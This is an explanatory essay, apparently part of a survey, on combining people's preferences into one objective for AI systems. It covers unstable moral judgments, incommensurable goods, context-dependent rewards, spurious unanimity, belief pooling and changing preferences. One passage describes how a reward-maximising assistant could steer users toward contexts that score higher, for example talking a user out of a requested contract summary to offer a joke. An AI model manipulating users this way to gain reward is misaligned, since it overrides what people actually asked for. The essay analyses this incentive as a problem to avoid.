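Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, and checked how often two models would choose the same patient. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of a simulated participant who followed fixed rules agreed just 89% of the time. That leaves a gap of about nine points between real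 people and the simulated participant.

A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates. Among 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, answers changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when some differences favoured one patient and some favoured the other. Several of the same researchers ran both studies, so the follow-up isn't an independent replication, and the participants in both were laypeople judging imaginary patients. But Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of trolley-type dilemmas in which 8–20% of participants switched sides.

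People who waver are also harder to model. Keswani and colleagues found that individual models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Some participants came to rely more on their favourite feature as the sessions went on. Fatigue or a more settled view could explain this, but their choices alone can't show whether they had changed their minds.

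How wavering affects a pooled result depends on who wavers. If everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, a 68% majority for patient A will look like 63% (0.68 × 0.86 + 0.32 × 0.14). The lead shrinks but never reverses. But if 55% of people usually pick patient A and waver 20% of the time, while the other 45% always pick patient B, A gets only 44% of the answers and loses.

That result might be right under a rule that adds up utilities, because people tend to waver when they value the options almost equally. A developer who wants each person to count equally should ask everyone several times and use each person's most common answer.

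### Goods that share no scale

Asking repeatedly doesn't help if a person has no common measure for the options. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that we value things in different ways. We use a tool, admire a painting and love a friend. On her view, someone who names a price for giving up a friend is treating the friend as the wrong kind of good, however high the price.

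The political theorist Michael Walzer similarly argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that medical care should go to those who need it and public office to those qualified for it, while markets can distribute ordinary commodities. Suppose two patients want the same hospital bed, two candidates want the same post and two shoppers want the same coat. If Walzer is right, knowing all six people's utilities exactly would not justify using one aggregation rule for all three decisions.

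A utilitarian can reply that these principles are merely good ways to maximize total utility. Sick people gain most from medical care, and everyone gains from competent officials. This explains much of the pattern, but Walzer would object to selling a public office to a rich candidate even if the sale raised the total.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Anderson to argue that some preferences have gaps. They imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may consider neither option better, yet not consider them equal. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, but it might not. A scoring rule has to rank one option higher or score them as tied, and either would misrepresent the person's view. This is a problem for aggregation because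 a single objective would need a rate for trading political freedom against material security, and the person doesn't have one.

Judgments that depend on a task are less of a problem. One explanation of photosynthesis may be better as a first lesson and another better as revision notes. If two annotators choose differently because one was asked about first lessons and the other about revision notes, they aren't disagreeing. A developer who records the question with each answer can pool the two kinds of judgment separately. If the developer discards the question, it becomes hidden context, and a reward model can't distinguish its effect on the answers from a conflict of values.

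### Why a reward may not carry over to new contexts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use these points to argue that a reward learned in one context is a poor guide to other contexts. They start from the idea that people form preferences by weighing several values. In a narrow context, people are usually willing to decide how much each value counts. They weigh quality against cost when they buy groceries, time against comfort when they plan a trip, and correctness against length when they want help with a maths problem. An annotator's choice records the result of this weighing, not the reasons for it. A model fitted to such choices learns the trade-offs people made in that context, but the data don't show which ones they would make elsewhere.

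Many different explanations can also fit the same choices. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they probably like apples more. But a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other sequence fits the evidence just as well, and is useless for predicting what they will buy next week. Developers exclude such functions by assuming that preferences have a simple structure. Predictions about new contexts depend on that assumption as well as the data.

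The experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues supports the argument, since the scores from a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness didn't indicate which answers were safe. However, reward models take the prompt as input, and developers train them on many kinds of prompts. A model could learn from this variety how people's priorities shift between settings. The argument therefore gives developers a good reason to test reward models in unfamiliar contexts, but it doesn't prove that they will fail there.

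Learning people's values instead of their preferences would not remove the problem either. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also brings jobs. Concern for the community can be a reason to defend the factory or to oppose it, so an AI system that knew only how much people care about their community could not tell which side they would take.

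Alignment researchers have paid little attention to such questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 widely cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Most of those papers left values undefined and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

### Writing the context into the outcome

The standard reply to examples like Sen's is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different outcomes, so a guest can consistently rank taking an apple and leaving one first, going without second, and taking the last apple third. Bossert and Suzumura treat the invitation to tea in this way. The guest prefers tea in a house she presumes to be free of cocaine to staying at home, and prefers staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine. She learns from the offer of cocaine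 that the house is of the second kind.

In the apple example, they propose keeping the outcomes simple and separately listing the options that a norm forbids on each menu. The guest then chooses the best option that the norm permits. Because politeness forbids taking the last apple, a single ranking that puts having an apple above having nothing explains both of her choices.

Either method lets a developer keep using one objective, but both need a lot of data. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and describes each context by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user is a child and whether there is an emergency. That makes 1,024 contexts, with about 98 comparisons in each. Even if all 98 compare the same two answers and people prefer one by 55% to 45%, the other will come out ahead about one time in seven. With twenty facts, there are over a million contexts, and only about one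 in ten has any data. The developer can use data from similar contexts, but only by assuming that judgments carry over between them, which is doubtful if values depend on context.

It is also not obvious which differences in the setting should count as creating a new outcome. If any difference can, no pattern of choices is inconsistent. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A can claim that "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are different outcomes. Lists of forbidden options have the same weakness. If we suppose a norm forbids everything a person didn't choose, any behaviour is consistent with being indifferent between all the options. Bossert and Suzumura don't defend arbitrary norms, but their method allows almost any list of them.

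In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome suggested a limit: treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This seems sensible, but we can't learn from choices alone what it is rational to prefer, so Sen's point applies again. In AI, setting this limit is also a moral decision. For example, the pooled choices of Moral Machine players favoured the young, but the German ethics commission said that cars must ignore age.

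A reward that depends on the context creates another problem if the system can influence its context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system that maximises total reward across contexts has an incentive to seek out the contexts with the highest rewards. Suppose a good joke scores 9 and a good summary of a contract scores 4. An assistant that plans ahead can gain 5 points by persuading a user who wants the summary to accept a joke instead.

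Worse, the difference between the 9 and the 4 may be meaningless. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, never answers to different prompts, so under the Bradley–Terry model their choices only determine the gaps between scores for that prompt. If we add 10 to the score of every contract summary, the reward fits the data equally well, but the assistant can now get more reward by steering users towards contracts.

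An assistant that only tries to give the best reply to the current prompt has no incentive to change the subject. To remove that incentive from more ambitious systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using preferences that rank outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but don't compare one sequence with another. They say it is unclear how to build this at scale. It would also mean giving up the complete ranking that a single objective provides.

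### Adjusting the weights to the context

A developer could instead leave the outcomes as they are and change how much each moral view counts. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) starts from a common way of handling disagreement between moral theories. Every action has a rating under each theory, and each theory's weight is the share of people who support it. The system picks the action with the highest weighted average rating. Szabo and Modgil adjust the weights separately for each action, according to how well suited each theory is to evaluating that action in the circumstances.

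Szabo and Modgil give the example of a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It has time to save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict this well. They argue that a theory that judges actions by their consequences should therefore have less weight in rating the option of saving the insulin, but keep its full weight in rating the rescue of the patient, where the result is clear.

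This can lead to a strange result. Call saving the insulin *l* and saving the patient *r*, and suppose two theories have equal support. The first theory's rating of *l* relies on a poor forecast, so we multiply its weight for *l* by one-ninth. Rescaled to add up to 1, the two theories' weights for *l* are 0.1 and 0.9.

| | Rating of *l* | Weight on *l* | Rating of *r* | Weight on *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
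| First theory | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Second theory | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | 2.8 | | 5 | |

The robot saves the patient, although both theories rate saving the insulin higher. This violates the Pareto principle, applied to theories instead of people. It couldn't happen if each theory's weight were the same for both actions, because saving the insulin scores one point higher under each theory and would score one point higher in any weighted average of the two.

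Szabo and Modgil prove that the Pareto principle fails for this kind of averaging under both methods they propose for adjusting weights. The reversal is possible whenever one theory's rating of *r* is higher than another theory's rating of *l*, as 9 is higher than 2 here. In their own version, saving the insulin wins 1 to 0 on one theory and 4 to 3 on the other, but saving the patient wins overall, 2.61 to 2.2.

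They don't think this is a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern that holds within each one. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where they say women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

We can turn the numbers in the table into an example of this. Suppose an easy department admits every woman who applies and 90% of the men, while a hard one admits 20% of the women and 10% of the men. If 10% of the women and 50% of the men apply to the easy department, and the rest apply to the hard one, the university admits 28% of the women and 50% of the men.

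The arithmetic is the same as in the Berkeley case, but that doesn't justify the robot's choice. To find out whether Berkeley's departments were biased against women, we would look at the admission rates within each department, since the overall rates also reflect where people applied. By the same reasoning, we should compare *l* and *r* within each theory, and *l* is better under both.

A more basic objection is that doubts about a forecast belong in the ratings, not the weights. Suppose that under the first theory, saving the insulin rates 10 if the blockade lasts and 0 if it doesn't, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance it will. Saving the insulin should then rate 6 under that theory. At equal weights, saving the patient wins by 5 to 4. The robot makes the same choice as before, but the theories now disagree, so it hasn't overruled a unanimous preference. If the corrected rating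 were still above 9, saving the insulin would rate higher under both theories, and the robot would have no reason to do otherwise.

Using different weights for different actions also makes the result depend on where the zero is on each theory's scale. If we subtract 10 from both of the first theory's ratings, they become 0 for *l* and −1 for *r*, so *l* is still ahead by one point in that theory. But with the weights in the table, *l* now wins overall by 1.8 to 0.

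In Szabo and Modgil's defence, a robot with little computing power may not know how unreliable its forecast is, so it may be unable to correct the rating. Lowering the weight could then be a crude safeguard. They also give reasons for adjusting weights that have nothing to do with forecasts. In one example, a driverless car in a narrow tunnel can avoid killing three pedestrians only by swerving in a way that would probably kill its passenger. In a wider tunnel it could scrape along the wall instead, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. When the car has this option, sacrificing the passenger goes beyond what morality requires, so Szabo and Modgil would give less weight to the theory that recommends it.

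This is another example of menu-dependence, because adding an option changes how people judge an existing one. The ratings can account for this too, since a moral theory can rate the swerve lower when the car has an alternative.

A safer way to use context is to let a view's weight change from one decision to another, but keep it the same for every option within a decision. The Pareto principle then holds within each decision, but it can still fail for a policy that covers several decisions. Suppose an assistant gets equal numbers of medical and legal questions. Ann is a nurse and Ben is a lawyer, so the developer gives Ann 90% of the weight on medical questions and Ben 90% on legal ones. Because they already know their own fields, each cares more about the assistant's answers in the other's field.

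| Policy | Medical questions | Legal questions | Average for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's way on medicine, Ben's way on law | Ann 8, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 8 | 4 |
| Ben's way on medicine, Ann's way on law | Ann 0, Ben 10 | Ann 10, Ben 0 | 5 |

Both of them prefer the second policy, but the developer's weighted average is 7.2 for the first and only 1 for the second. Harsanyi's theorem excludes such cases because it requires each person's weight to stay the same whatever happens. The developer could avoid the conflict by treating Ann's training as evidence about which medical answers are accurate, rather than as a reason to give her satisfaction more weight than Ben's.

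## What happens to the objective when beliefs differ and new information arrives?

People disagree about facts, such as whether Ann's medical answers are accurate, as well as about what they want. Harsanyi's theorem excludes disagreement about facts by assuming that everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. Without that assumption, people can all prefer the same policy for contradictory reasons. A planner who respects every such agreement can no longer maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

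### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen, here called Hugo and Karl, who agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back out. Suppose each man values winning at 1, losing at −2 (the paper uses −5) and not fighting at 0. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected value from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, and he prefers to fight.

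But one of them will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will add up to −1 however the duel ends. The expected total is therefore −1 under any belief they could share. If both thought Hugo had a 60% chance of winning, Hugo would expect −0.2 and Karl −0.8, and neither would want to fight.

Philippe Mongin coined the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where everyone agrees on a choice only because their conflicting values and conflicting beliefs cancel out. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives the example of a proposed bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a richer, fast-changing neighbour. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to sweep away the old way of life and welcomes this. The other group treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Both groups therefore want the bridge,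 and an international organisation will build it as soon as they agree.

Mongin argues that the organisation should give this agreement no weight. A planner needs a reason to rank one option above another, and people's preference alone isn't one. Their reasons for that preference could be, but here those reasons conflict. This doesn't mean the organisation should refuse to build the bridge. Gilboa and his co-authors likewise argue that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they don't say that the duel shouldn't take place.

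A developer can't spot such cases in reward-model data, which record annotators' choices but not their reasons.

Spurious unanimity can also arise from a very small disagreement about the facts. Suppose a city can build either a museum, which Ines wants, or a stadium, which Omar wants. Ines thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and Omar thinks there is a 31% chance. Under one plan, the city builds the stadium if it rains, or if it stays dry and a wheel with a 28% chance of landing on red does so. Otherwise it builds the museum. Ines gives the stadium a 49.6% chance (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.28), so she thinks the museum is more likely. Omar gives the stadium a 50.3% chance. Both prefer this plan to the same plan with the buildings swapped, but their agreement is not evidence of which building the city needs. Mongin shows that under the standard theory of subjective probability, any difference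 in beliefs, combined with opposite preferences between two outcomes, produces infinitely many agreements like this.

### Why the planner ends up siding with one person

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) looked for a procedure that forms a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone. They required the group to adopt any belief that everyone shares, and never to choose an option if everyone prefers another. They proved that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one particular member.

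Suppose a planner judging the duel gives Hugo's utility a weight of w and Karl's a weight of 1 − w. The duel is then worth 3w − 2 to the planner if Hugo wins and 1 − 3w if Karl wins. If w is between a third and two-thirds, both values are negative, so the planner opposes the duel whoever seems likely to win. To respect the men's agreement, the planner has to give one of them more than two-thirds of the weight and also believe that the same man has more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Other bets that both men would accept further restrict the planner's weights and beliefs.

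Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming that the group forms its beliefs and values separately. He assumed that the planner respects unanimity and satisfies the same axioms of rational choice as everyone else. If the planner has to follow only unanimous strict preferences, the planner must adopt either one person's beliefs or one person's utilities. Under the stronger Pareto principle, which also lets one person's strict preference decide when everyone else is indifferent, no planner can satisfy the conditions.

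Both of Mongin's results assume that people's beliefs and tastes are diverse enough. If everyone has the same beliefs, the planner can add up their utilities, as Harsanyi proposed. If everyone has the same tastes, the planner can average their beliefs.

The problem extends beyond duels. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, point out that the theorem also casts doubt on the common practice in economics of judging institutions such as financial markets by whether everyone expects to gain from them. Traders often expect to gain because they disagree about what will happen.

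### Averaging beliefs as well as values

Most writers respond by weakening the Pareto principle and keeping the planner rational. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the principle only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. The duelists disagree about those probabilities, so the planner is free to oppose the duel.

They proved that a rational planner satisfies this restricted principle exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and the planner's probability for any event is a weighted average of people's probabilities. The first condition is also the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem. The second is more surprising, because the principle doesn't mention averaging beliefs.

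The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a 50% chance. Everyone is then indifferent between receiving a prize if the event happens and receiving it if it doesn't. The planner must be indifferent too, and so must also give the event a 50% chance. Gilboa and colleagues show that if the planner agrees with everyone on such events, the planner's other probabilities must be averages of people's probabilities. With equal weights, the planner gives Hugo a 50% chance of winning (the average of 85% and 15%), expects a total of −1 from the duel and opposes it.

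*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* uses a different restriction, counting only agreements that would remain under beliefs society could consider reasonable, and arrives at the same averaging. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) require that some single belief would give everyone the same preference if they all held it. The duel fails this test because Hugo would want to fight only if his chance of winning was above two-thirds, and Karl only if Hugo's chance was below a third.

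All these restrictions require the planner to know what people believe, which is hard to infer from their choices. A farmer who would rather win $100 in a drought than $100 otherwise may think a drought is likely, or may need the money more in a drought. Dietrich (2021) observes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that choices can't separate these explanations unless we assume that how much people value an outcome doesn't depend on the circumstances. A developer who wants to detect spurious unanimity therefore has to ask annotators what they expect to happen as well as which answer they prefer.

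### What happens when evidence arrives

Averaging also fails when people learn something. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that detailed answers about coming off antidepressants lead to fewer medical emergencies, and Tomas thinks the chance is only 10%. Then a study finds a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

Under Bayes' rule, Ruth and Tomas each multiply their odds by four. Ruth's odds go from 9 to 1 up to 36 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Tomas's go from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 9, or 31%. If the group averages these new beliefs, it arrives at 64%. If it had averaged before reading the study, it would have started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and updated to 4 to 1, or 80%. The group's belief therefore depends on whether it pools opinions before or after reading the study.

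An outsider could exploit this. Before the study, the group should be willing to pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, with a refund if the study's result is unfavourable. After a favourable result, it should be willing to sell the same ticket for 64 cents. The group therefore loses 16 cents if the result is favourable and breaks even otherwise.

A group can also fail to carry out its own plans. In Dietrich's version of the duel, one man may have a better weapon. With Dietrich's numbers, a group that averages its members' beliefs values the duel at −0.75. By the group's own beliefs, learning that the man has no such weapon should raise the value to 0.08, so the group should plan to allow the duel in that case. But when the men update separately on this news and the group averages their new beliefs, the value is −0.19, and the group forbids the duel.

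*Geometric pooling* avoids these problems. For two people with equal weights, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| | Ruth | Tomas | Average | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After it, updating separately and then pooling | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
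| After it, pooling first and then updating | | | 0.80 | 0.80 |

This is because the group's odds are the square root of the product of Ruth's and Tomas's odds. If the evidence multiplies each person's odds by four, it also multiplies the group's odds by four.

Dietrich proved that this is the only way for a group to stay rational over time, under the following conditions:

- *Dynamic rationality*: when everyone learns something, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
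- *Minimal Pareto*: if everyone has the same beliefs about everything and is indifferent between two options, so is the group.
- *Continuity*: small changes in people's preferences don't make the group's preferences jump.

If people's values stay the same and there are at least three possible states of the world, the group must combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs geometrically. The theorem doesn't choose the weights, and a person's utilities can get a different weight from their beliefs, but neither weight may change as beliefs change. Harsanyi's theorem is the special case in which there is nothing to learn.

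One drawback of geometric pooling is that if anyone whose beliefs have a positive weight gives a possibility zero probability, the group must too, and no later evidence can change that. Dietrich rules out the worst cases by assuming that there is at least one possibility that nobody excludes.

The geometric pool also depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Suppose someone asks Ruth and Tomas why detailed answers might fail to reduce emergencies. Ruth gives a 1% chance to readers misjudging their doses and a 9% chance to people stopping the drug when they should have stayed on it. Tomas gives the first explanation 89% and the second 1%. Neither has changed their mind about whether detailed answers help, but the geometric pool for that claim rises from 50% to 71%, while the ordinary average stays at 50%. Dietrich replies that averages aren't stable in practice either, because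 people revise their own probabilities when someone points out possibilities they hadn't considered.

*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging still works if people learn only about statements to which they had all given the same probability. In the paper's example, three people each think there is a 70% chance that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions, but they disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. If they learn that the strain is real, their average view on immigration is the same whether they average before or after updating. Much of the evidence people care about doesn't meet this condition. For example, Ruth expects studies to favour detailed answers and Tomas expects the opposite.

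That difference in expectations explains why averaging failed. Suppose the study had an 80% chance of a favourable result if the claim was true and a 20% chance if it was false. Ruth would then have given a favourable result a probability of 74%, and Tomas 26%. If the group averages their updated beliefs with weights of 74 and 26 instead of equal weights, it gets 80%, the right answer. Under Bayes' rule, Ruth gets more weight because she predicted the evidence better. Dietrich points out that weights based only on people's current beliefs can't achieve this unless one person has all the weight, so the group also has to remember what each person predicted.

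### When a wrong forecast costs influence

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) apply the same shift in weights to people's *utilities*. They ask what policy people with different beliefs should give a shared AI system if they want the policy to be Pareto optimal. This means that no other policy would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off, judged by each person's own beliefs when they build the system.

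Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

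No robot with fixed weights on their utilities can follow it. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below a third, Bob does. In between, they share it. (If her weight is exactly a third or two-thirds, the robot has a tie to break, but however it breaks the tie, Alice or Bob still expects less than 27.)

Critch and Russell proved that a policy satisfies the full Pareto principle only if, at every step, the system maximises

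w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ is Alice's starting weight, P₁ is the probability she gave in advance to everything the system has since observed, and E₁ is her expected utility by her own updated beliefs. The second half contains the same quantities for Bob. If the two start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while sharing it scores 20.

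The proof uses an imaginary coin flip to decide whether Alice's or Bob's picture of the world is true, with the starting weights as the probabilities. A policy that satisfies the Pareto principle maximises expected utility in this imaginary situation. After each observation, Bayes' rule updates the probability that the coin picked Alice's picture, and that probability determines her weight. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, they would always agree on how probable the observations were, so the weights would stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula would apply.

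The weights can change a lot. A second signal like the first would make the ratio 81 to 1. Even if Alice gave each event only a 60% chance and Bob gave it 40%, she would have about 58 times his weight after ten such events had happened. If an event happened that Bob had given no chance, he would permanently lose all his influence.

With equal weights, the group in Dietrich's model cuts the cake in half, since 20 + 20 is more than 30, and stops the duel. Critch and Russell's system bets the cake and lets the duel go ahead, because each man expects 0.55 from the duel. Both approaches use Bayes' rule to learn from evidence, but they disagree about the Pareto principle. Dietrich applies it only when people have the same beliefs about everything, while Critch and Russell apply it to every choice, including those where people agree only because their beliefs conflict. To do so, they give up the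 idea that the group has a single set of beliefs and a fixed scale of values.

### Is it fair to lose influence for being wrong?

Alice and Bob both wanted the bet, so Bob can't easily complain that the robot followed the policy he asked for. Critch wrote the paper with rival countries in mind, which might share a powerful AI system or race to build their own. If each country is confident in its own forecasts, it will expect more from a shared system that rewards good forecasts than from one with fixed weights, so it may be more willing to cooperate.

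But the two sides can't both get the benefit they expect. Gilboa and colleagues point out that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. If Alice liked icing and Bob liked sponge, a trade could leave both better off. Their bet about the colour instead leaves one of them with nothing and reduces the total from 40 to 30.

Bob's error is a good reason to trust his next forecast less, but the penalty reduces the weight of his interests, even though cake is worth as much to him as before. Dietrich's rule lets evidence change Bob's beliefs without reducing that weight, whereas under Critch and Russell's he could even lose influence over matters unrelated to his forecast. Neither person cared about the cake's colour until the robot used it to settle their bet. Similarly, a user who wrongly predicted an election could lose influence over how an assistant answers medical questions.

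Consent is harder to get than the example suggests. Critch and Russell assume that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs when they set up the system and still sees no reason to change their own. They call this assumption "critical", because people normally revise their views when they learn that others disagree. They also note that such a contract helps only if people remain willing to uphold it after losing their bets.

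Two governments with expert advisers might meet these conditions, but the users of a public assistant don't, because they never see one another's forecasts or agree to stake their influence on them. People with less access to information would also tend to predict worse, so they would gradually lose influence under the rule. For a public system, fixed weights on people's interests are easier to defend, even though everyone might expect to do better by betting their influence.

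### Separating what people want from what is true

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, think one theorem shouldn't settle both how to weigh people's interests, which is an ethical problem, and what the group should believe, which is a problem about evidence. How a group should combine beliefs also depends on where those beliefs came from.

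An example from Mongin shows why. Suppose a tenth of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's ball. A planner then asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Both say 10%, so any average of their answers is also 10%. But someone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90%, so both must have drawn white balls, which makes the total two, an even number.

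The two people agree on the probability only because each lacks the other's information, which Mongin and Pivato call *complementary ignorance*. Since they agree on the probability and would both rather bet against an even total than on it, the restricted Pareto principle of 2004 requires the planner to bet against it, and that bet is certain to lose. If the two people told each other their answers, they would work out the truth.

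Geometric pooling gets the right answer if the planner asks about all four combinations of balls. Each person has ruled out the combinations in which their own ball is black, so the only one left is two white balls. But if the planner asks only whether the total is even, geometric pooling also gives 10%. Surveys usually collect people's conclusions and miss the information behind them.

Pivato and Tchouante separate the two problems by using events on whose probabilities people with very different beliefs almost agree. Ruth and Tomas may disagree about tomorrow's highest temperature. But if a thermometer could measure it precisely enough, both would give a chance of almost exactly one in ten that the fourth decimal digit will be a 7. The further along the digit is, the closer their probabilities get. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to choices that depend on such events,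 as people's probabilities for them get closer and closer. They prove that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, but that the planner may hold any beliefs.

A second theorem, about beliefs, applies the Pareto principle to choices with only two possible results that everyone ranks in the same order. If each person assigns a definite probability to every event, the planner's beliefs must be a weighted average of theirs. The theorem does not restrict the planner's values.

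The second principle is harder to accept than the first. In the urn example, it keeps the planner at 10%. It would also prevent an AI system from believing something that the evidence supports but all its users think unlikely. However, a developer can accept the first theorem without the second. The system would then take its values from its users and its beliefs about the safety of a dosing schedule from clinical trials.

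### People who are unsure of their own beliefs

So far, everyone has had an exact probability for each event, but most people are less precise. Ruth might put the chance that detailed answers reduce emergencies between 60% and 90%. In a model named after the economist Truman Bewley, she considers one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in her range. Otherwise she reserves judgment.

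This vagueness makes agreement easier. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) studied planners who are unsure in the same way. By the account in Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, they proved that a planner who follows the full Pareto principle may use only probabilities that fall within the ranges of everyone whose utility has a positive weight. If Tomas's range is 40% to 70%, the planner can count both him and Ruth by using probabilities between 60% and 70%. If his range is 10% to 50%, it doesn't overlap with Ruth's, and the planner has to ignore one of them. (The theorem assumes that each person cares about some difference between outcomes that leaves everyone else indifferent.)

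Nakamura shows that the overlap isn't enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. The planner can then give everyone positive weight only if they all share a most plausible belief. Suppose Ruth and Tomas both consider anything from 40% to 90% possible, but Ruth finds 65% most plausible and Tomas 64%. The planner must still ignore one of them. So the impossibility returns even when people almost completely agree, which makes the full Pareto principle an unrealistic requirement for any large group.

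Reserving judgment can also produce a spurious unanimity of its own, even among people with identical beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, whom they call Ann and Bob, choosing between the status quo and a reform. The status quo gives both of them 0. The reform's effects depend on which of two situations arises:

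| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 |
| Total | −40 | −40 |

Both politicians think that the chance of situation A is between 20% and 80%. Ann expects 10 from the reform if the chance is 80%, and Bob expects 10 if it is 20%, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. Kurata and Nakamura consider the principle that if nobody judges one option to be at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. But the reform's total is −40 in both situations, so a planner who gives Ann and Bob equal weight should prefer the status quo. Ann and Bob agree in their refusal only because each relies on a different end of the same range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under this principle, society can give everyone's tastes positive weight only if everyone has the same single, exact belief.

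They avoid the problem by applying the principle only where people's tastes agree. Society must then account for every combination of people's beliefs. Suppose both politicians would now gain 30 from the reform in situation A and lose 70 in situation B, so that it is worthwhile only if the chance of A is at least 70%. Ann thinks the chance is between 60% and 80%, and Bob thinks it is between 20% and 30%, so neither would say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. If society used only Ann's highest figure, 80%, it would still adopt the reform. The new rule prevents this by requiring society to include at least one weighted average of Ann's 60% and Bob's 30%, and likewise for every other pair of their probabilities. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) prove a similar result for people who are unsure of their tastes instead of their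 beliefs.

The protection comes at a cost, because the more beliefs society has to take into account, the fewer pairs of options it can rank.

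## What if the preferences themselves change?

Evidence can change what people ask for without changing what they want. If Ruth wants whichever answer does the least harm, and a study convinces her that dosing schedules are dangerous, she will switch from the full answer to the guarded one. A developer can handle this by updating the beliefs attributed to Ruth. But people also come to want different things, and an AI whose objective was fitted to their old preferences may then act on wishes nobody still has.

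### Discovering a preference and acquiring one

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example of a discovery. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he looks inside, he will ask for box B, because he still wants the diamond.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a less clear case. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but love it after one bite. The bite gives her a new desire, but she also learns from it about the tastes she already had.

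Other changes are harder to describe as discoveries. People's preferences drift as they get older. Some people set out to change their own, for instance by studying music they don't yet enjoy. Hardship can weaken preferences, so that a girl whose village has never had a school stops wanting one. Friends, advertisers and AI systems can also change what people want.

These changes may look identical in a developer's data, but they call for different responses. It seems right to follow the music student's new taste, and wrong to treat the girl as satisfied because she no longer asks for lessons. If a system counted her current preference, it could satisfy poor people most easily by keeping their hopes low. Telling her that a school could open next month would help show why she stopped asking. She may want to go, which would mean she had only thought it impossible. If she still doesn't, hardship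 has changed what she wants, and information alone won't undo that.

### Asking what people would want if they knew more

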